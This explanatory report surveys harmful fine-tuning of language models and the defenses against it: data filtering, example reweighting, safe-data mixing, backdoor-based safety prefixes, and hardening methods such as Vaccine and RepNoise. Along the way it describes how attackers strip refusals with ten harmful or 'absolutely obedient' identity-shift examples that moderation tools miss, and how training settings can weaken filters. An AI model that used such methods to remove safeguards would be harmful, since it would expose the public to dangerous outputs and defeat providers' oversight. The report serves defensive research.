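# Filtering fine-tuning data, hardening models beforehand and repairing them afterwards: how the defenses against safety loss compare

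## What is harmful fine-tuning, and at which points can it be countered?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's refusals. A company can cause it without noticing while adapting a chatbot to its customers, and someone who wants a model to explain how to build a bomb can do it deliberately, sometimes with ten examples. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses since 2023, and where each one acts depends on how a model learns to refuse.

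A developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning this way, along with whatever the text contains about poisons and fraud. In safety training, also called safety alignment, the developer then trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or collects ratings of its answers and trains it toward the ones people prefer. The model then refuses harmful requests, but it retains most of what it learned in pre-training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment "a delicate veil" for this reason in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*.

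Fine-tuning is a further round of training, usually short, that fits the model to a particular job. Each example has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user message *u* and the answer *a* that the model should learn to give. Training searches for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes those answers as likely as possible:

minimize over Δθ: Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The fine-tuning loss is summed only over the user's examples. It has no term that rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so the model keeps refusing them only if the changes that improve it at the user's task happen not to affect its refusals.

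Many services and most experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. LoRA can still remove a model's refusals, since a small change to the weights can be enough.

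### What the first experiments found

Several groups reported in October 2023 that fine-tuning could remove safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5.

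Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five passes raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 updated the weights only five times, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of data points. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially.

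The second attack used ten examples, none of them openly harmful, to teach the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open every answer by agreeing. After ten passes over these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 87.3% of the test instructions received the highest harmfulness score.

The third experiment had no attacker. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. With Alpaca, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. With Dolly, the rises were somewhat smaller. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to decline harmful requests.

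Huang and colleagues safety-trained a Llama-2 model, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of harmful examples and SST2, a collection of film-review sentences that the model must label as positive or negative. As the harmful share of the mixture rose, the model fitted its old safety examples less well. In a companion test on harmful data alone, it also came to fit harmful answers that were not in its training data. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, so a customer who checked only that task would not have noticed the problem.

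In the same set of tests, fine-tuning on clean SST2 data did little damage. This seems at odds with the Alpaca result, but the two datasets are very different. SST2 trains a model to give one-word labels, while Alpaca trains it to comply with many varied requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that benign examples alone can compromise safety in models that already follow instructions. Benign data is therefore a real risk, but the size of that risk depends heavily on the data and the model.

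### A fine-tuning service, step by step

Suppose a firm wants a customer-support assistant and collects 1,000 unfiltered conversations from an old forum, 100 of which contain a harmful request followed by an answer that complies. The firm uploads them to a fine-tuning service, whose provider trains its own model on the data and keeps the weights.

The firm first uploads a file with one conversation per line. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, the same number that sufficed for Qi and colleagues, and suggests starting with 50. The provider may inspect the file at this stage. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which date from the GPT-4o period, a job fails before training if the data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity.

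The provider then trains the model on its own machines, but the firm controls some of the settings. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, users can set the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights.

Before deployment, the last stage, the provider may test the finished model. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category of harm and blocks a model that fails too many test examples in any category. The provider then hosts the model and gives the firm a name to call it by, but never the weights.

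The provider can defend the model at three points along this path. Before the firm's file exists, the provider can change the model so that later training erodes its safety less. This is hardening, which papers call alignment-stage defense or immunization. Once the file arrives, the provider can remove risky examples (data filtering), give them less weight, or add safe ones. These are data-side defenses. After training, the provider can try to restore the refusals that the model has lost. This is repair, which papers call post-fine-tuning defense or realignment.

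Blocking a model at the last check protects the public, but it isn't repair, because the firm is left with nothing even though 900 of its 1,000 examples were fine. The provider also can't easily rerun all of its safety training after every job. According to Huang and colleagues, safety datasets are so large that this would be too expensive to do for each customer, and the extra training may damage the skill the customer paid for. Researchers therefore look for repair methods that are cheaper and more targeted.

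Another group of defenses changes the training algorithm. Some freeze parts of the model, and others penalize it for drifting too far from where it started. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, penalize an attention pattern that they associate with learning harmful answers. Surveys usually group these methods with data-side defenses as "fine-tuning-stage defense" because both act while the user's job is running. The distinction matters in practice because a provider can clean a data file without changing its training code. This report uses algorithm changes as a point of comparison for hardening, data-side defenses and repair.

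OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for several of OpenAI's models and for open models such as Llama-3.3-70B.

### Who controls what

Most research on these defenses shares one threat model, a set of assumptions about what each side can do. The user supplies the data, and the percentage of it that is harmful is called the harmful share. It is 10% in the firm's file and zero in the benign case that Qi and colleagues tested with Alpaca. The provider controls the training and may filter or alter the data. Researchers usually also assume the provider has two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful prompts with refusals and one pairing them with harmful answers. Huang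 and colleagues insist that the second must not overlap with the attacker's examples, because stopping an attack the defender already knows doesn't show that the defense works against unknown ones.

The user in this scenario may be careless, like the firm, or hostile. Huang and colleagues describe a hostile user who poisons a model to frame the provider, which may face the legal consequences because its own servers deliver the harmful answer. They consider the careless user more common.

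Two common assumptions are questionable. Huang and colleagues assume that the user has no control over training settings, but Microsoft lets customers adjust three of them. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the loss of safety, even on benign data, so a defense that works at a researcher's settings may not work at a customer's. The second assumption, made by Liu and colleagues in *Surgery*, is that the harmful and benign examples in a file can't be separated, but data filtering works only to the extent that they can.

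When a model's weights (its parameters) are open, anyone can download and train the model without the developer's oversight, so the user controls both the data and the training. The developer can act only before release and therefore can't use defenses that require it to handle the user's training data or the fine-tuned model.

### How to tell whether a defense works

A defense should ensure that the fine-tuned model gives few harmful answers and still performs the user's task about as well as it would have without the defense. Researchers report both harm and usefulness because either goal is easy to meet alone. A provider could keep all of the model's refusals by not training it at all, or get the full task accuracy by training on the user's file unchanged and accepting the loss of safety.

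| Measure | Scale | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 0 to 100% | Percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judges unsafe |
| Attack success rate | 0 to 1 | Fraction of harmful prompts with which the model complies |
| StrongREJECT score | 0 to 1 | How useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request |
| Task accuracy | Usually 0 to 100% | Performance on the job the user fine-tuned the model for |

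A tester might give the firm's model 500 new harmful prompts and run the answers through a classifier. If the classifier flags 138 answers, the harmful score is 27.6%. The tester would then measure task accuracy on support questions that were not in the training file. The harmful score in this example is realistic, since Liu and colleagues obtained the same score after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, with no defense. A clean file of the same size gave 15.1%, so the harmful examples accounted for 12.5 points. A perfect filter could have lowered the score by at most those 12.5 points.

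Scores from different judges are not comparable, even when they share a name or a scale. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a warning and then gives half of the instructions. A GPT-4 grader might score this 3 or 4, and Qi and colleagues would not count it as harmful because their reported rate includes only 5s. A safety classifier might well flag it. Some papers simply search for stock refusal phrases, which might or might not count the answer as a refusal, depending on how the warning begins. The same answers can therefore yield a harmfulness rate of 20% in one paper and 40% in another. Classifiers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that one from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, passed 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

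Even with one judge, small gaps mean little. In the undefended runs by Liu and colleagues, raising the harmful share from 10% to 15% lowered the harmful score from 27.6% to 25.8%, though the extra harmful data is unlikely to have made the model safer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines this problem in 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, some of which differ only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes details such as the order of the training examples. As the title indicates, fine-tuning makes safety scores less consistent as well as worse, so a lead of two or three points from a single training run is weak evidence that one defense beats another.

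## How does controlling the fine-tuning data protect a model?

In ordinary fine-tuning, every example in the support firm's file counts equally, and nothing in the loss rewards refusals. A provider that controls the data can change both. Suppose it gives each of the firm's examples zᵢ a weight wᵢ, and also trains on safe examples sⱼ, which pair harmful requests with refusals. With ℓ for the loss on one example, training becomes:

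minimize over Δθ: Σ wᵢ · ℓ(zᵢ; θ + Δθ) + Σ ℓ(sⱼ; θ + Δθ)

Ordinary fine-tuning sets every wᵢ to 1 and has no second sum. Filtering the fine-tuning data sets wᵢ to 0 for risky examples, down-weighting gives them values between 0 and 1, and adding safe examples introduces the second sum. Filtering and down-weighting depend on telling risky examples from safe ones, but an example's text often doesn't show whether it is risky.

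### Filters that judge the text

The filter that needs the fewest resources is a content classifier, the kind of tool that websites use to moderate posts. OpenAI's Moderation tool scores a text in several categories of harm. Llama Guard is a version of Meta's Llama that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama Guard each request together with its answer and ranks the examples by the probability that they are unsafe. The answer matters as much as the request, since a question about poison is good training data if the answer is a refusal.

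A classifier doesn't need access to the model that the customer wants to train, so a provider can run the same check for every model it offers. But at the error rates that Huang and colleagues found for the BeaverTails classifier, a filter would let through about 8 of the firm's 100 harmful conversations and delete about 33 of the 900 good ones. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety guardrails with a similar number of harmful examples, ten, but they trained on those ten alone, while the firm's data would still include hundreds of harmless conversations.

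### Why harm can be invisible in a single example

Even a classifier that judged every text correctly would miss part of the risk, because examples that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Qi and colleagues taught a model to be obedient with ten examples, known as identity-shift data. Each contains an ordinary request and a helpful answer, so a moderator who read it would be right to find it harmless. But the assistant obeys in all of them, and the model extends that pattern to requests that aren't in the file.

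Qi and colleagues also tried the obedience prompt on the original models, without fine-tuning. It was too weak to break the models' safety training and often triggered refusals. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the models largely stopped refusing when given the same prompt, and Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose by up to 72.1 percentage points.

A provider could try to block every example that assigns the model a role, but this would remove a lot of good data. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes role-play as a natural part of instruction datasets, where a model might play a medical professional or a tourist guide. Hu, Huang and colleagues found in *GradShield* (2026) that OpenAI's Moderation tool could not distinguish identity-shift examples from harmless data at all. Attackers can also design data to look harmless, so a clean result from a classifier is weak evidence that a file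 is safe.

The problem also arises without an attacker. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked the examples in Alpaca by how likely they were to weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 riskiest and tested it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 0.035 to 0.39. It was 0.185 after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and zero after fine-tuning on the 1,000 least risky.

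The risky examples tended to be long, point-by-point answers. Between 516 and 872 of the 1,000 riskiest examples for each model had this form, compared with 276 per 1,000 in Alpaca as a whole. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that refusals are usually short, and that training on long lists disrupts a model's habit of refusing. If so, even a harmless example, such as an eight-step cake recipe, could weaken a model's safety somewhat.

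Zhang and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model's internal activations (the numbers each layer computes from a text) before and after benign fine-tuning. Afterwards, the activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they had shifted in the direction associated with compliance. The model could apparently still detect harmful requests and had become more likely to answer them. A filter for this kind of damage has to estimate how far a training example pushes the model toward compliance, which requires access to the model.

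### Scoring an example by its effect on the model

GradShield is a filter that makes this estimate from gradients. Hu, Huang and colleagues begin with a direct definition of the harm that an example z does. Train the model on the whole file, train it again without z, and compare the two:

harm(z) = Safety(trained without z) − Safety(trained with z)

This would take 1,001 training runs for the firm's file, and several times as many to average out the effect of the random seed. GradShield instead estimates what one training step on z would do.

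Let L be the model's loss on z and S a measure of its safety, with higher values meaning safer. The gradient ∇L records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training wants the loss to fall, so it moves the weights the other way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

θ_new = θ − η∇L

For a small step, the change in safety is approximately the gradient of S multiplied by the change in the weights:

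S(θ_new) − S(θ) ≈ ∇S · (θ_new − θ) = −η(∇L · ∇S)

GradShield's score is the dot product ∇L · ∇S. Because of the minus sign in the last expression, a positive score predicts a loss of safety. Many optimizers rescale the gradient before each step, and GradShield rescales ∇L in the same way.

In a model with only two weights, if ∇L = (1, 2) and ∇S = (0.5, 1), the score is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step changes the weights by (−0.01, −0.02). The first change lowers safety by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and the second by 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, for a total of 0.025, which is the learning rate times the score. Safety falls because the loss and the safety measure rise in the same direction, and training moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the loss. The table compares this example, A, with two others.

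| Example | ∇L | Score, with ∇S = (0.5, 1) | Change in safety at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.5 | −0.025 |
| B | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1, −1) | −0.5 | +0.005 |

The method needs a safety measure with a gradient, and the attack success rate doesn't have one because it counts whole answers as successes or failures. Hu, Huang and colleagues instead use the first word of the model's reply to a harmful prompt. They take the model's raw score for "I", as in "I cannot help with that", and subtract its raw score for "Sure". This measure is crude, but it closely follows the real change in the model's behavior. The Llama models they tested began every reply to a harmful prompt with "I" before harmful fine-tuning, and "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 25 training steps, depending on the model. Even when the researchers rewrote the harmful answers to begin with "I", training on them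 raised the score for "Sure", and the filter caught them.

Hu, Huang and colleagues prove that, on average, the learning rate η times GradShield's one-step score equals the true leave-one-out harm, with an error of order nη² after n training steps. Removing one example changes the weights by an amount of order η. This changes each later step's effect on safety by an amount of order η², and there are up to n such steps. Relative to the harm being estimated, the error bound is proportional to nη, so doubling the learning rate or the number of training steps doubles it.

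Customers who can set their own learning rate have a reason to choose one at which the estimate is less reliable. In *DataRx* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold generally improved accuracy on the customer's task.

The theorem also averages over the weights that the model passes through during training and over many harmful prompts, but in practice GradShield uses only the initial weights and a single prompt. The choice of prompt seems to matter little, since scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others. However, the filter stopped working when Hu, Huang and colleagues computed scores with a model that harmful fine-tuning had already compromised. If a customer returns to fine-tune the same model again, the provider should therefore compute the scores with the original model.

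#### Choosing the threshold

The provider doesn't know how many harmful examples a file contains, so it can't fix a cutoff in advance. GradShield sets the cutoff in a loop:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole file and test its safety. If it passes, release it without any filtering.
2. If it fails, score every example and fit two descriptions to the scores, one with a single bell curve and one with two.
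3. If two curves fit much better, the file probably contains two kinds of data, so cut between them. Otherwise, remove every example whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Fine-tune the original model on what remains and test it again. If it is still unsafe, lower the cutoff. If it is safe but poor at the customer's task, raise the cutoff.
5. If no cutoff passes both tests after a set number of rounds, reject the job.

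In the firm's file, 900 scores might cluster near 0 and 100 near 3, and the cut would fall between the clusters. If the scores form a single bell curve, the rule removes about 2% of the file whether or not those examples are harmful. This waste is tolerable because GradShield filters a file only after it has produced an unsafe model. But if the safety test in step 1 misses a problem, the filter never runs.

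Scoring takes one backward pass per example, about as much computing as one extra training pass through the data. Hu, Huang and colleagues put the overhead at 25% for a job with four passes, but that figure covers only the scoring. A contaminated file also needs a second fine-tuning run, which brings the total to nine passes (four for the first run, one for scoring and four for the second run), compared with four for an undefended job. A clean file adds only the safety test. GradShield kept the attack success rate at 0.06 or below in its main tests.

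#### Filters that use internal activations

Another group of filters compares activations, which takes less computation because it needs no gradients. Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), the method behind the Alpaca ranking, first looks for the layer that most influences refusals. It scales each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counts how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound risky. In Llama 3, the 13th layer had the greatest effect. LARF then computes two averages of that layer's activations, one for harmful requests paired with refusals and one for the same requests paired with compliant answers. An example's score is its similarity to the compliant average minus its similarity to the refusal average. DataShield, from Zhang and colleagues, measures how much further the answer in the fine-tuning file lies along the compliance direction than the model's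 own answer would. Another method with the same name, from Wu, Qi and colleagues' *DataShield* (2026), combines scores from several models so that one assessment can be used for other models. It can also exclude a risky passage from the loss and keep the rest of the example.

LARF scored all of Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, while a gradient-based rival took three hours on four. Faster scoring still leaves the main limit of filtering benign data, which is that the remaining examples can make the model less safe. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the rest. With Alpaca, the attack success rate on one test set was 0.14, close to the original model's 0.13. With Dolly, it was 0.60, down from 0.79 without filtering but still far above the original model's rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the combined effect of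 all the training examples, each contributing a different amount. If they are right, no cutoff can solve the problem, because the examples that are kept still push the model in the same direction as those removed. Li, Li and colleagues also accept that filtering alone can't fully prevent the damage.

### Giving risky examples less weight

A filter must keep or drop each example. If it drops a harmless example, the model learns nothing from it, and if it keeps a harmful one, that example has its full effect. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, avoid this choice with the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which adjusts the weight of every example during training. They are a different group from the one that developed GradShield.

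The scheduler stores a number uᵢ for each example in the user's file and converts these numbers into weights that sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

The provider also supplies a set of safe examples, 1,000 in the main experiments. Each round has two updates. The first trains the model on the safe examples and on the weighted user examples together:

θ ← θ − c · ∇[Σ ℓ(sⱼ) + Σ wᵢℓ(zᵢ)]

The second compares the loss on each user example with the weighted average loss, ℓ̄:

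uᵢ ← uᵢ − c · wᵢ · (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

Here c is a step size. The rules lower an example's weight when its loss is above average and raise it when its loss is below average. The full rules also include prior terms, scaling factors and a little random noise.

Suppose a file has three examples with equal weights of 0.33 and losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0. The average loss is 1.4. One update with an unrealistically large step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.42, 0.39 and 0.18. The third example now counts for less than half as much as either of the others, and the gap widens as training continues.

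This protects the model because the third example is likely to be the harmful one. The safe examples train the model to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful answer is hard for it to learn and the loss on that answer stays high. The firm's ordinary support conversations don't conflict with refusals, so the loss on them falls quickly.

The method needs the comparison with the average. When Hu, Shen and colleagues used uᵢ directly as the weight instead, each update subtracted an amount proportional to the loss. The loss is always positive, so every weight fell and the model learned little from the user's file.

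The method is Bayesian because Hu, Shen and colleagues derive its rules by treating the model's parameters and the examples' weights as unknowns and asking which values are probable, given the safe data and the user's file. The random noise in each update makes training draw samples from that probability distribution. They also built a version in which a small neural network reads an example and predicts its weight, so the provider can apply what the network learned from one file to the next.

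A high loss is only indirect evidence of harm, because a harmless but unusual support question may also be hard to learn. Hu, Shen and colleagues found that most benign examples, but not all, ended up with high weights. A more worrying possibility is that an example that lowers safety could keep a high weight because it is easy to learn. The scheduler uses only how badly the model fits an example, while GradShield's score depends on the direction in which the example moves the model.

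The weights also can't all be low, because they sum to 1. If a user uploads only harmful examples, some of them must keep substantial weight, so protection has to come mostly from the safe data. Hu, Shen and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples for that case and still report harmful scores below 2%.

### Adding safe examples

The simplest way to use safe examples is to mix them into the user's file. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred safe examples, about 3% of the training data, and made a Llama model substantially safer with no significant loss of general ability. Later papers call this method SafeInstr. The provider doesn't have to identify any risky examples, so the method can also counter damage from data that no filter would flag.

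Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safe examples made a model refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A support assistant might then decline to explain how to kill a frozen program.

If the provider mixes in too few safe examples, fine-tuning still makes the model less safe. In the two-weight model above, example A lowers safety by 0.025 per step and example C raises it by 0.005. If every safe example were like C, the provider would need five to cancel each harmful example like A. Hu, Shen and colleagues criticize mixing in general for the same reason, since the provider must add more safe data as the harmful share rises but doesn't know what that share is.

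The choice of safe examples matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues, the group behind the first DataShield, mixed random samples from three public safety datasets into seven kinds of task data. The results varied widely, and some mixtures made the model less safe. They then divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models they tested, training on the prompts the model had answered led to lower attack success rates than training on those it had refused.

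The DataRx method ranks safe examples by comparing each one's refusal with the model's own answer to the same prompt. It measures how strongly the activations for each response resemble those of other refusals, and ranks examples higher when the gap between the two is larger. When safe examples made up only 1% of the data, DataRx lowered Llama 3's average attack success rate across the seven tasks to 0.14, compared with 0.59 when they were chosen at random. A provider could get much more protection from the same number of examples by first finding out which harmful requests its model still answers.

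#### BackdoorAlign

A backdoor is usually a hidden phrase that an attacker plants in a model to trigger bad behavior. BackdoorAlign, a method from *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses the same idea for defense. The provider puts a secret prefix in front of each safe example and mixes these examples into the user's file, so the model learns to associate the prefix with refusing harmful requests. After deployment, the provider silently adds the prefix to every prompt.

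This lets a few safe examples have a large effect. The official implementation uses 11, with a prefix of 150 tokens. The user's data can't easily weaken the association, because the user doesn't know the prefix and none of the user's examples contain it. However, the protection depends on the prefix. If someone could send the model a prompt without it, there would be much less to counteract what the model had learned from the harmful data.

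#### Lisa

Lisa (lazy safety alignment) trains on safe examples and the user's data at separate times. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, first tried simply alternating between the two, with a number of training steps on each before switching. In their test, 10% of the user's data was harmful. Training on that data alone gave a harmful score of 51.6%. Splitting the steps equally lowered the score to 46.0%, but with only a tenth of the steps on safe examples it was 48.4%.

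A provider wants to spend as few steps as possible on safe data, since it pays for them on every job. Huang, Hu and colleagues traced the weak results of uneven splits to drift. During a long run on the user's data, the weights move far from where the safe data left them, and a short run on safe data can't bring them back. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for distance to both phases. With f for the loss on safe examples and h for the loss on the user's, each cycle solves two problems in turn:

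safe phase: minimize f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_user‖²

user phase: minimize h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_safe‖²

In these formulas, w is the model's weights, w_user is the weights at the end of the last user phase, and w_safe is the weights at the end of the last safe phase. The penalty is zero at the start of a phase and quadruples when the distance from that starting point doubles. The constant ρ sets the penalty's strength. If ρ is zero, Lisa reduces to simple alternation, and if it is very large, the model hardly learns anything. The penalty lowered the harmful score by up to 6.54 percentage points compared with alternation alone, with almost no loss of task accuracy. Lisa limits how far harmful examples can move the model, but it doesn't remove any of them, and they still count fully in every user phase.

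### What the provider needs

| Method | What it does with the data | What it needs besides the user's file |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Removes examples with harmful text | A classifier |
| GradShield | Removes examples that would lower safety | The model's gradients, harmful prompts and a safety test |
| LARF, DataShield | Remove examples that resemble or encourage compliance | The model's activations, and harmful prompts with both refusals and compliant answers |
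| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Lowers the weight of examples that conflict with refusals | Safe examples and a modified training loop |
| SafeInstr | Mixes in safe examples | Safe examples |
| BackdoorAlign | Mixes in safe examples with a secret prefix | Safe examples and control of every later prompt |
| Lisa | Alternates between safe and user data | Safe examples and a modified training loop |

Most of these methods depend on reference examples, and a large safety dataset isn't necessarily a good one. Li, Li and colleagues blame the weak performance of a rival filter, SEAL, on its reference set of more than 100,000 supposedly safe examples, some of which weaken a model's refusals.

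The provider must also be able to see the user's data, or at least process it, and must control the training. Someone who runs the training can put back examples that a filter removed, reset every weight to 1 or leave out the safe examples.

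## How is a model hardened before anyone fine-tunes it?

Hardening takes place before the user's fine-tuning file exists, so it doesn't depend on what the file contains or who runs the training. Additional ordinary safety training doesn't make a model resist later fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to refuse another 10,000 harmful questions and then fine-tuned it on harmful answers. The resulting models averaged 0.74 to 0.76 on a classifier's harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, depending on the strength of the attack, compared with 0.47 to 0.74 without the extra refusal training. Hardening methods therefore train how a model will respond to further training as well as how it answers now.

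### What hardening should achieve

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by Rosati and others, sets out four conditions that a hardened model should meet: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

Resistance concerns the number of training steps an attacker needs. Let H(θₜ) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful fine-tuning, and let φ be the highest level that the developer will accept:

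strong resistance: H(θₜ) ≤ φ for every t

weak resistance: H(θₜ) ≤ φ for every t up to T

Here T should be more steps than the attacker can afford. Suppose a developer accepts a harmful score of up to 5%, and the model exceeds it at step 2,000. The model has weak resistance against an attacker who can afford 1,000 steps, but none against one who can afford 10,000. The definition excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, since no change to a released model could stop them.

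Stability means the hardened model performs harmless tasks about as well as the original and is no easier to trick with cleverly worded prompts. Generalization means its resistance extends to harmful examples the developer never had. In the easier case, these come from the same domain as the developer's examples, such as new harmful questions. In the harder case, they come from a different domain, as when the developer hardens the model against toxic text and the attacker trains it on harmful questions.

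A hardened model is trainable if it learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as it would have needed without hardening. The paper treats trainability as optional because a model nobody can train is still safe from harmful fine-tuning, but it warns that such a model would give people with innocent purposes a reason to undo the defense. For a fine-tuning service, trainability is essential because its customers pay for training.

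### Four loss templates

Researchers have tried many ways to meet these conditions. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen methods, twelve of them published since 2025, and found that they reduce to four loss templates. All four start from ordinary safety training:

L_align(θ) = L_safe(θ) + L_cap(θ)

L_safe is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, and L_cap is the loss on good answers to harmless ones. Each template changes the training loss or adds to it so that it also represents a future attack. Several also use L_harm, the loss on answers that comply with harmful requests. An attacker wants L_harm to be low, because the model then gives such answers readily.

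Zloczower and colleagues also distinguish anchoring from self-destruction. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction lets the model learn them but is meant to ruin its general ability in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

### Robustness to small perturbations

One template trains the model to keep refusing even when something disturbs its internal workings:

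minimize over θ: max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_cap(θ)

Training prepares the model for the worst disturbance δ in a limited set Δ. δ changes either the weights or the activations, depending on the method. The constant λ sets how much general ability counts.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), one of the earliest hardening methods for language models, disturbs a model's activations during safety training. Huang, Hu and Liu fine-tuned a safety-trained model on datasets with different shares of harmful examples, then ran its original safety examples through it again. The activations for those examples had shifted, and the shift was larger when the harmful share was higher. They called this harmful embedding drift. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning adds a change V to that matrix, the output becomes Wx + Vx, so the drift is Vx. The developer can't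 know V in advance, but can train the model to keep refusing harmful requests even when an unknown vector of limited size shifts its activations.

Each training step takes two passes through the model:

1. Run a batch of harmful requests and refusals, and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations.
2. Scale the gradient to a chosen length ρ, which gives the perturbation ε = ρg/‖g‖.
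3. Run the same batch again with ε added to the activations, and update the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with gradient g = (0.3, 0.4) and ρ = 2. The gradient has length 0.5, so the perturbation is ε = (1.2, 1.6). It raises the loss by about 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.0. To a first approximation, no other perturbation of length 2 would raise it more. The weights then have to change so that the model still refuses despite this perturbation.

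Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary safety training. It trains on refusals and doesn't need examples of harmful answers. However, the evidence that drift causes the loss of safety is only correlational, since both increase with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. Later in 2024, several of the same researchers argued that refusals alone may not give a developer enough information to counter an attack.

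Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OASIS* that methods of this kind do not ensure that their perturbations are independent of the direction in which harmful data would push the model. They say that the two directions often conflict, and that the perturbation can then help the model acquire the harmful features it was supposed to resist. OASIS removes the part of the perturbation that lies along the harmful gradient. If that gradient pointed along the first axis in the example above, the perturbation (1.2, 1.6) would become (0, 1.6).

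OASIS also concentrates training on the layers that matter most for safety and chooses them adaptively. Across four models and three tasks, it reduced harmful scores by about 60% relative to competing defenses, so if a competing defense scored 25%, OASIS would score about 10%. Unlike Vaccine, it needs examples of harmful answers to compute a harmful gradient.

### Removing harmful information

Robustness training leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place. Another template tries to remove it:

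minimize over θ: L_align(θ) − βL_harm(θ) + αR(θ)

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly. R penalizes useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces, and α and β are constants.

RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, follows this template with a three-part loss. The loss trains the model to keep predicting harmless text well, to predict harmful answers badly, and to produce activations for harmful text that look like random noise.

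The noise term is necessary because a model can predict harmful answers badly while its middle layers still hold the information needed to produce them. A short round of fine-tuning can then reconnect those layers to the output. Let X be the harmful input, Z the activations and Y the output, and let I(A; B) measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the output depends on the input only through the activations, it can't reveal more about the input than they do:

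I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

If the activations for harmful text were pure noise, I(X; Z) would be zero and the output could carry no information about the request. RepNoise pushes the activations toward noise by penalizing, at each layer, the statistical distance between batches of activations and batches of random numbers.

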